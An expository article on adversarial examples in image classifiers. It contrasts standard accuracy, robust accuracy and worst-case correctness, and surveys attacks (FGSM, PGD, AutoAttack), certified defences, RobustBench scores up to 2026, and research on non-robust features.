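# Adversarial examples and the gap between average-case accuracy and worst-case correctness

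## Accuracy on average and correctness on every input

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as a long list of pixel brightnesses, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "ostrich" or the digit 3. It is usually a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network labels most of a large collection of example pictures correctly. Engineers then count its correct answers on a test set of examples that weren't used in training. They usually assume that the training and test examples come from the same data distribution, which determines how likely each pair of picture and label is. If they do, the classifier should be right about as often on new pictures from that distribution as it was on the test set.

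That prediction is about an average, but computer scientists also judge algorithms by their behaviour on the least favourable input. *Distributional Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2020) compares the two approaches. Worst-case analysis requires no assumptions about which inputs will arrive, while average-case analysis assumes a probability distribution over inputs and measures the algorithm's average performance. Roughgarden finds many uses for average-case analysis, but he warns that for some problems it encourages people to overfit their solution to one assumption about the distribution. In image classification, the gap between average and worst-case performance turned out to be very large.

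### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They started from a natural expectation: if a network labels a picture correctly, it should give the same label to a picture that looks identical. To test this they took an image x, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f answer l:

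minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. For every network and sample they tried, they found an altered image that the network misclassified and that people could hardly tell from the original. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled a random selection of slightly altered pictures "ostrich".

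Random noise did far less harm than tailored changes. One small network misclassified 1.54% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28. Tailored changes with a typical size of 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy to 0% on the altered images, while larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors. Even under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, about half of the answers were still right.

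Networks trained separately on different images also shared some of these faults. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Changes tailored to a network from one half, scaled up to size 0.1, produced 43% errors in a network trained only on the other half, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

Szegedy et al. (2013) asked how a network that generalises well can go wrong on inputs very close to nearly every test image. They guessed that adversarial examples have such low probability that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

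A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker needs no elaborate search. Training works by pushing down a number called the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the loss J responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises it:

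altered input = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that a type of network with an error rate of about 1% on ordinary MNIST test digits misclassified 89.4% of them after each pixel was changed by up to ε = 0.25. People can still read the altered digits easily. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. For GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, the paper gives an example in which ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to cause an error. It concludes that such classifiers have not learned the concepts behind the labels, and compares them to a Potemkin village because they work well only on the kinds of inputs that usually occur.

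### Three criteria of success

Let D be the data distribution, (x, y) an input and its label from D, and Δ the set of changes δ that an adversary may make to an input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) chooses Δ to capture similarity as people perceive it, and uses the set of changes that alter each pixel's value by at most ε. This set is convenient but incomplete, because rotating a picture by a few degrees changes many pixel values by a large amount and leaves the object recognisable. The right choice of Δ depends on the application.

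An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ, with δ in Δ, that the classifier mislabels even though the correct label is still y. This definition assumes that even inputs nobody has labelled have a correct label. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) makes this assumption explicit with a ground-truth function that assigns every possible input its true label. No one can write that function down for photographs, so researchers assume that a small enough change doesn't alter the true label.

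Standard accuracy is the probability of a right answer on an unaltered input:

Pr( f(x) = y ), with (x, y) from D

Robust accuracy is the probability that the classifier is right on an input and on all its permitted alterations:

Pr( f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ ), with (x, y) from D

Worst-case correctness involves no probability. For a stated domain X, with g(x) as the right answer to x, it requires that

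f(x) = g(x) for every x in X

Standard accuracy, robust accuracy and worst-case correctness are listed here from weakest to strongest. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because the permitted changes include leaving the input as it is. Worst-case correctness implies that both accuracies are 100%, provided that X contains all the altered inputs and the permitted changes don't affect the right answer. However, high standard accuracy doesn't imply high robust accuracy, and 100% on both doesn't imply worst-case correctness.

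Robust accuracy covers the worst case around each single input, because the condition must hold for every δ, but it is still an average across inputs. Mądry and colleagues try to minimise a quantity with the same structure, the expected value over D of the largest loss within Δ. Suppose that some kind of picture turns up once in a million draws and the classifier gets every such picture wrong. Its robust accuracy can still be 99.9999%. Inputs that never occur under D, and that lie far from anything that does, have no effect on the figure.

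Average accuracy can leave most of the input space unmeasured. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network they had trained on digits. In 98.35% of cases, the network assigned a probability above one half to some digit.

Worst-case correctness is attainable in small, well-defined domains. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies a model with 64⁴ valid inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run every one. It also gives proofs that divide the inputs into groups and bound the model's performance within each, so the bounds hold for any distribution over valid inputs, including one an adversary picks.

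When inputs can grow without limit, it is impossible to test them all, so showing that a system is correct on every input requires a proof. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) gives such proofs for small trained blocks that work with a language model and answer questions about families by following chains of statements. In all 23 successful training runs, the block is provably right at every size, provided that the context has no cycles and the language model gives the block the correct input. The proof check also caught an error that random testing had missed in a block from a failed run. That block was right on all 3,000 random contexts when it ran until it settled, but the system reads the answer after a fixed number of loops, and at that point the block is wrong on chains of four or more statements. Success on 3,000 random trials supports an error rate below roughly 0.1%, at 95% confidence,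 but only under the conditions of the trial, which here differed from the conditions of use.

Correctness on every input is much harder to establish for image classifiers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, too many to test one by one. A proof would need a specification of correctness, and there is none without a formula for g, the function that gives each image its correct label.

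### An example with 10,000 features

The gap between standard and robust accuracy can be calculated in a toy problem, simplified from a construction in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has 10,000 features, which are independent given the label, and each is normally distributed with mean 0.03y and variance 1.

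The sign of a single feature matches the label with probability Φ(0.03), or about 51.2%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is barely better than chance. The average of all 10,000 features still has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a classifier that answers with the sign of the average is right with probability Φ(3), or about 99.87%, which is the highest accuracy any classifier can reach on this distribution.

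An adversary that can move each feature by up to 0.06 can shift every one by the full amount against the label. This changes each feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The standard deviation of the average stays at 0.01, so the classifier is now right with probability Φ(−3), about 0.13%. Each shift is only 6% of one feature's standard deviation, too small to notice by looking at a single feature.

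No permitted change hurts this classifier more, so 0.13% is its robust accuracy at ε = 0.06. For a general limit ε the robust accuracy is Φ((0.03 − ε)/0.01), which falls off steeply:

| Largest shift per feature (ε) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% |
| 0.03 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 15.9% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% |

If a coin toss instead decides whether each feature shifts by +0.06 or −0.06, the shifts nearly cancel. They move the average by about 0.0006, and accuracy stays at about 99.86%. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast between noise and tailored changes in real networks. In the toy problem, the adversary's shifts do more damage because they all push the same way, even though each is the same size as a random shift.

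The shift needed to make the classifier fail also depends on the number of features. With d features of mean 3y/√d, standard accuracy is Φ(3), or 99.87%, for any d, while the shift that makes the classifier fail is 6/√d. That shift is 0.6 for a hundred features and 0.006 for a million, so accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases.

The example has two limits. First, the features do not fully determine the label, since an input with a positive average occasionally comes from y = −1, so there is no function g and worst-case correctness does not apply. Second, once the adversary has shifted the features, the input looks exactly like an ordinary input of the opposite class, so it is only an assumption that the right answer has not changed. The construction of Tsipras and colleagues includes one more feature that usually equals the label and that a small shift cannot reverse, so the shifted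 input still carries some information about the original label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls features like the 10,000 weak ones non-robust, because they help to predict the label but a permitted change can reverse the correlation.

### The linear explanation

The sign of an average is a special case of a linear classifier, which computes a score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and answers with its sign. If each feature xᵢ may move by at most ε, then the term wᵢxᵢ can change by at most ε|wᵢ|. The adversary can reach that limit in every term at once by choosing the direction of each shift to suit the sign of its weight. So

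largest change in the score = ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

In the toy problem, every weight is 1/10,000 and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. The score can change by at most 0.06, which is twice the typical score's distance from zero (0.03).

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by calculating how much small changes to the input can shift a linear model's output. If each of n features can change by at most ε and the average absolute weight is m, the largest shift is εmn. This grows in proportion to n even when ε stays fixed, whereas independent random changes add up only in proportion to √n. For linear models the argument is simple algebra, and measurements agree with it. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25. Adversarial examples therefore do not require a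 deep or complex model.

It is less clear whether the formula also explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because designers choose nearly linear components to make networks easier to train. They pointed to the success of their one-step attack, which treats the loss as linear around the input. They also followed the network's output along the direction of attack and found wrong answers over a broad, continuous range of ε. This counts against the comparison with the rational numbers, which suggests that errors would occur in fine, scattered pockets.

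*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a more direct test. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. Under the linear explanation, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the network was significantly less linear along the line between them than along a line in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation. The result does refute the claim that the network is one linear function between the two images, but it may not refute the looser claim that the network is close to linear there. Slopes on either side of a boundary can be nearly equal, so the output can stay close to linear across many regions. The result does not affect the formula for linear scores.

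Goodfellow and colleagues drew the broader conclusion that labeling test data correctly does not imply that a model understands its task. In more neutral terms, the issue is what we can infer from a score about a model's mechanism, the computation it carries out. A mechanism that is right on every input will score well, but it is doubtful whether a high average score is evidence that the mechanism is right on every input. This matters for selection theorems, which show that an agent that succeeds under some selection criterion has a certain internal structure, such as a model of its environment. If the proof requires success in every situation but training selects only for success on average, the theorem's conclusion may not hold for the systems that people actually train.

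## How worst-case accuracy is measured and where it stands

An exact measurement of robust accuracy would have to cover every permitted change to each input. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Researchers usually let each value move by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, written as ε = 8/255. Each value can then take up to 17 levels, which gives up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of one photograph.

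Testers have to search for harmful changes using the model's own gradients as a guide, because random sampling doesn't reliably find them. In the toy example with 10,000 features, shifting each feature by 0.06 in a random direction has less than a 1 in 10⁵⁴⁰ chance of moving the average far enough to make the classifier mislabel a typical input. A tester could try a billion random changes on every input and still report an accuracy above 99%, even though the classifier's robust accuracy is 0.13%.

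### Projected gradient descent

Where the fast gradient sign method takes a single step, projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used as their main attack, takes many smaller ones and corrects its course along the way:

1. Start at the original image x, or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute how the loss J responds to each pixel of the current image, and move every pixel by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss.
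3. Project the result back into the perturbation set. Any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value returns to the limit, and any pixel outside the valid brightness range returns to the nearest valid value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then check whether the model gives a wrong label.

With Π for the projection, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) )

If an attack can change each pixel by at most 8 and moves it by 2 per step, a pixel that starts at brightness 100 reaches 108 after four upward steps. A fifth step would bring it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the loss now rises when this pixel gets darker, because other pixels have changed, the next step takes it to 106. The one-step attack can't make this correction because it computes the gradient only at the original image.

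Extra attack steps can lower the measured accuracy of the same classifier by searching more thoroughly for adversarial examples. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes results for a defended CIFAR-10 classifier that is right on 86.36% of unaltered images. Its accuracy is 60.44% under the one-step attack, 52.70% under 20 steps of PGD and 51.07% under 100 steps.

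All of these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that input, but the model may also fail on inputs where the attack didn't find a change that causes an error.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Different attacks miss different adversarial examples, so evaluators combine them and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Measured this way, the same defended classifier has a robust accuracy of 49.73%, lower than under any single attack in the combination. AutoAttack, the usual standard, lowers it to 48.10%.

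AutoAttack runs four attacks, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square Attack. The two APGD attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and they differ in the loss they maximize. APGD-CE uses the ordinary training loss, while APGD-DLR uses a measure of the gap between the model's top scores that doesn't change when all the scores are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, so it is useful against models whose gradients are a poor guide for the other three attacks.

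Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to published models. Their worked example uses 50 CIFAR-10 images and a robust model from 2019. The model labels 46 of the images correctly before any attack. APGD-CE causes errors on 19 of those and APGD-DLR on one more, which leaves 26 of the 50 images, or 52%, still labeled correctly. Accuracy under a simple PGD attack was 58%. Fifty images give only a rough estimate, and the leaderboard figure for this model is 59.53%.

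The leaderboard also accepts results from attacks designed for a specific model, and it is meant to record the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy. Its figures can therefore fall as attacks improve.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given input alters the model's answer. The share of test inputs with both a certificate and a correct answer is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy.

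Randomized smoothing is a certificate method that works with almost any network f. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the answer f gives most often. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and p₂ an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, both estimated from the samples at a chosen confidence level. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the distance within which the answer cannot change as

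r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability function Φ. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so r = 0.64.

The guarantee holds because noisy copies of x and noisy copies of a slightly shifted x have almost the same distribution, so f must give each answer with nearly the same probability on both. In the worst case, a shift of length s lowers the probability of the top answer from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − s/σ), which reaches one half at s = 0.64. An average that random sampling can measure therefore yields a worst-case guarantee, but only for the smoothed classifier, whose answer is itself a kind of average, and not for f.

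The radius is also small compared with the changes allowed in the usual test. It is a Euclidean length, and changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. A radius of 0.64 guarantees the answer only for changes of up to about 3/255 per value.

Bound propagation certifies a model's output without sampling. It starts from the range of values that each pixel may take, works out the range of every unit in the first layer, and carries these ranges through to the output. If the lowest possible score for the chosen label is higher than the highest possible score for any other, the certificate holds. Simple ranges ignore how units depend on one another, so they can be too wide. For example, if two units both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the method gives it a range of −2 to 2. This excess width builds up from layer to layer,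 so a model can be robust on an input and still get no certificate. Cullen and colleagues add that the method's time and memory requirements grow with the size of the model, and that it requires changes to training.

They also warn that a certificate doesn't show that the answer is right. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same answer and so earns a certificate on every one. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, its standard and robust accuracy would both be 10%.

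Certified accuracy on large photographs falls quickly as the radius grows. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research nonprofit FAR AI, gives figures for DensePure, then a leading certified method. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, DensePure had about 84% standard accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 77.8% at one radius and 54.6% at three times that radius.

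### Defences that hid their gradients

Without a certificate, a defence can look strong because the attack has no gradient to follow. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't affect its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The measured robust accuracy then equals the standard accuracy. But a larger change within the limit can still move many pixels to the next level and cause an error.

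Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They found it in seven of the nine defences they examined from one machine-learning conference, and broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. They computed the gradient through steps such as rounding as though those steps left their input almost unchanged. They averaged the gradient over many random draws to attack defences that add randomness.

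RobustBench, a benchmark by Croce and colleagues, generally accepts only models that have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop while they classify. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They exempt methods with provable guarantees.

Published defences kept failing after 2018. A version of the RobustBench leaderboard with entries up to late 2020 lists four CIFAR-10 defences from 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracy below 2%, despite standard accuracy of 89% to 94%. One had appeared at a leading conference in 2020. In 2024, the defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" combined predictions from a network's inner layers over several noisy resolutions of the same image. Zhang and colleagues retested it that year and found that its randomness and way of combining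 predictions hid the gradients. An attack adapted to the defence removed most of its apparent robustness.

In these failures, as in random testing, the evaluator takes a failed search as evidence that there are no failing inputs, even though the search had little chance of finding them. A high robust accuracy is more believable when people who wanted to break the model have tried and failed.

### Scores in 2026

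The RobustBench tables of May 2026 give these figures under AutoAttack:

| Images and limit | Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normally trained WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best robust model (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Normally trained ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best robust model (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

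The zeros are the most certain numbers in the table. An attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but accuracy can't fall below zero, so a stronger attack couldn't lower them. It could still lower the figures for the best models, which owe their robustness to adversarial training. On both sets of images, AutoAttack reduces the best model's accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points.

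The ImageNet comparison makes the robust model look better than it should, because ResNet-50 is an old and fairly small network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best ordinary models at 91.00% standard accuracy on ImageNet and 99.50% on CIFAR-10. It also ranks a different CIFAR-10 model first under AutoAttack, a variant named MeanSparse, with 75.28% accuracy. RobustBench lists that model at 73.10%, possibly because the leaderboard uses the lowest credible figure. Either way, the best score is in the low to mid 70s.

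Progress was quick at first. The model that Mądry and colleagues trained has a robust accuracy of 44.04% in the older CIFAR-10 table, and the best entry from 2020 reaches 65.87%. The current leader dates from 2024. In July 2026 Bunzel found no CIFAR-10 entry from after 2024, so the top score has stood for about two years. Methods may have stopped improving, or fewer researchers may now be submitting their models.

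### Has ordinary progress narrowed the gap?

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) examined how robustness changes with scale in 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often an alteration made a model mislabel an image it had previously labelled correctly. This failure rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images and by about 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size.

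The fitted line for data predicts a failure rate of about 36% at 1.2 million images and 23% at 22 billion. Increasing the data more than 18,000-fold therefore removes only about a third of the failures. This probably overstates the effect of data, because models trained on more images also tended to be larger and the line doesn't separate the two effects. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected collections did better than others trained on far more images.

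Zimmerli and colleagues also used a different kind of alteration in this study, applying visible masks, noise, changes of style and similar effects without access to the models' internals. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model defines another distribution of inputs, and the defender can train on samples from it. Success on such inputs is average-case success on a harder distribution. It doesn't show how the same models would fare against a search fitted to their weaknesses.

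The two normally trained models on RobustBench still have zero accuracy under small worst-case changes to their inputs. Neither model is large by current standards, so these results can't rule out some benefit from scale. But the evidence from Zimmerli and colleagues doesn't show that ordinary training has closed the gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy.

FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warned that worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind average-case ability, and used Go as an example. The Go program KataGo is stronger than any human, but researchers trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This result is evidence against the idea that a system becomes robust once it is good enough on average. The essay gave a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before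 transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

The RobustBench leaderboard has moved little since February 2023. A paper from that month reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, three points below the current best. Another reached 59.56% on ImageNet, where the record is now 59.68%. That record is only a few points above the ordinary accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, which RobustBench lists at 56.24%.

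This fits FAR AI's expectation that the gap would persist, but it doesn't show the gap widening. Bunzel dates the best ordinary ImageNet score to 2022, so standard accuracy on that test hasn't improved since then either. The scores are only indirect evidence about the essay's probabilities, because FAR AI counted robustness as solved once nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. A model could meet that standard and still mislabel altered photographs.

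### Whether small pixel changes are the right test

Gilmer and colleagues objected that research on small perturbations had little connection to real security. This research usually assumes that an attacker receives a random image from the data distribution and may make only changes that people can hardly see. Real attackers rarely face those limits. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can try to evade an automated copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. The viewers want to watch the match and don't mind obvious changes. Other attackers can choose their own starting image, or submit anything that wouldn't arouse suspicion.

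They therefore asked researchers who claim a security benefit to describe a plausible attacker and test against what that attacker could do. This seems right as a criticism of security claims, since a filter with excellent robust accuracy at 8/255 might still miss a cropped video. Fenaux and Kerschbaum judged in 2024 that the criticism still partly held, though they also saw a shift towards more realistic attacks.

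The objection has less force when the aim is to find out what a model has learned, and Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exclude such work from their criticism. If the claim is that training has produced a mechanism that is correct on every recognisable photograph of a cat, a single such photograph that the model labels a dog refutes it, whether or not an attacker would have made that picture. Small changes are useful for this test because they usually leave the right answer clear.

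Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Croce and colleagues compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 model with three robust ones on images with heavy artificial fog. The normal model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the robust models managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. They note that adversarial training helps on average across types of corruption. But fog lies outside the perturbation set these models were trained against, so their robustness did not protect them from it.

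## Predictive but fragile features in the data

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that much of the cause of adversarial examples lies in the data. Photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label well, even on new images. Training picks up these patterns because they help the classifier predict labels, and an adversary can exploit them because a small change is enough to reverse them. On this account, when a tiny alteration makes a classifier call a picture of a dog a cat, the alteration has added a pattern that usually goes with cats in ordinary photographs. Earlier explanations had placed the cause in the classifier, which perhaps had pockets of improbable inputs that training never reached, or perhaps had components that were too close to linear.

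### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. It might measure how furry an animal looks, or some statistic of the pixels that has no name. They consider two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and scale every feature to have mean 0 and mean square 1 so that a feature can't seem more useful just because its values are larger.

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

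E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data distribution D. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the sign of the feature matches the label, so the condition requires a positive correlation with the label.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if a correlation remains after an adversary has chosen the most damaging permitted change to each input:

E[ smallest value of y · f(x + δ) over all δ in Δ ] ≥ γ

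A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second even with γ = 0.

In the earlier example with 10,000 features, each weak feature has a usefulness of about 0.03, which falls to about 0.03 − ε when the adversary can shift the feature by ε. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the choice of Δ, since each of these weak features is robust for ε = 0.01 and non-robust for ε = 0.06.

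### Why average loss ignores robustness

Ilyas and colleagues describe a classifier as a weighted vote of features, which answers with the sign of b + Σ w_f · f(x). In a neural network, the features are the outputs of the penultimate layer, just before the final scores. The simplest loss for such a classifier is

loss = −E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ]

Multiplying this out shows that each feature contributes −w_f · E[y · f(x)], the negative of its weight times its usefulness. Robustness doesn't appear in the formula, so standard training treats two features with a usefulness of 0.5 identically, even if an adversary can reduce one to 0.4 and the other to −0.4. The losses that engineers use in practice are more complicated, but they also depend only on unaltered examples.

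Adversarial training instead minimises the largest loss that any perturbation in Δ can cause. If the two features respond to separate parts of the image, the adversary can apply the worst perturbation for each at the same time. Putting weight on the fragile feature then raises the loss, although weight on the robust one still lowers it.

The argument shows that nothing in standard training discourages fragile features, but not that training favors them. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights in small steps that lower the loss, can make training favor them. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves this for a two-layer network on artificial data in which the robust features are sparse and the fragile ones are dense. In this setting, standard training learns mainly the fragile features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens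 the robust ones. The proof assumes this difference in sparsity, so it can't establish whether photographs have it.

### Training images rebuilt from robust features

Nobody can delete a nameless feature from a photograph directly. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10, against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5. Spread evenly over an image, this is about 2.3 brightness steps per value.
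2. For each training image x with label y, compute g(x), the outputs of the network's penultimate layer.
3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its label, and adjust its pixels over 1,000 steps to bring its penultimate outputs as close as possible to g(x).
4. Store the adjusted image with the label y.

Suppose x shows a frog and the random starting image shows a truck. The robust network responds to the finished image much as it does to the frog. Patterns that this network does not use should remain as they were in the truck image. Because the starting images for frogs come from every class, those leftover patterns no longer predict the label "frog".

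The researchers then used standard training to train a new network on the rebuilt images and tested it on ordinary images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network as the filter.

| Training method and images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
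| Standard, rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, rebuilt with the normal network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training gave 4.49% robust accuracy on the original images and 48.20% on images rebuilt with the robust network. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps of projected gradient descent, lowered the accuracy by no more than two percentage points, so a weak test doesn't explain the gain. The results also held for new networks with a different architecture, so it is unlikely that the rebuilt images merely encode the robust network's weights.

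Fragility therefore depends on the data as well as the training method. The experiment is weaker evidence that the rebuilt images contain only robust features, because the robust accuracy of 48.20% is far below the adversarially trained network's 82.48%. Ilyas and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images, since robust accuracy was 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way.

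*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and found a larger shortfall. With changes of up to 3/255 per value, the network trained on rebuilt images had 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 83.2% for an adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%.

They also checked whether each successful attack at 8/255 affected four other networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights. In about 90% of cases, the altered image shifted the networks' combined output by at least a tenth of the typical difference between the two classes involved. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the attacks mostly used non-robust features of the data, and that such features had therefore returned despite the filtering. Their explanation is that the images don't fully determine the features,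 which also depend on how a network processes its input. A new network can fit the rebuilt images using fragile functions that the robust network didn't use.

### Training on labels that look wrong

A second experiment tests whether fragile features can teach a network to classify on their own. Ilyas and colleagues constructed a training set in which almost nothing else could help:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
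2. For each training image, choose a target class t.
3. Use projected gradient descent to alter the image, within a small limit, so that the classifier answers t.
4. Store the altered image with the label t.

To a person, the altered images look mislabelled. For example, a picture that still looks like a dog has the label "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered test images with their correct labels. If the alterations were just noise that happened to fool the first classifier, the new network would learn nothing about real cats from them, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be about 10%.

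The experiment used CIFAR-10, with changes of length up to 0.5, and Restricted ImageNet, with changes of length up to 3. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
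| Next class in a fixed order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The Restricted ImageNet figures are easy to misread because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes. If every class has the same number of test images, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. But the altered training sets don't encourage that answer. Random targets are spread evenly over the nine groups, and when targets follow the fixed order, no picture of a dog is labeled "dog".

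The two ways of choosing targets guard against different explanations. With random targets, the shape of a dog appears equally often with every label, so recognising it doesn't help the new network. However, the alteration might also push some robust features slightly towards the target class, and the network could learn from this leakage. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh, who found that the leakage could give only a small amount of test accuracy.

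The fixed order makes leakage an implausible explanation. Every cat has the label "deer", every deer has the label "dog", and so on through the list. The visible shape predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would call every real cat a deer and score 0% on the test. Using robust features therefore lowers test accuracy here, yet the network still reached 43.7%.

Training on examples altered using an adversarially trained network gave much lower accuracy, 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with the fixed order. Changes of this size rarely alter a robust network's prediction, so they add little of the target's fragile features. The 25.2% is still well above chance and may come from leakage, which should be greater when the alterations act on robust features directly.

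The effect has held up in repeated tests. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test images, and got 55% accuracy for random targets and 44% for the fixed order. Crawford and colleagues repeated the training on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. Their fixed-order result is ten points lower than the original, but more than three times chance accuracy.

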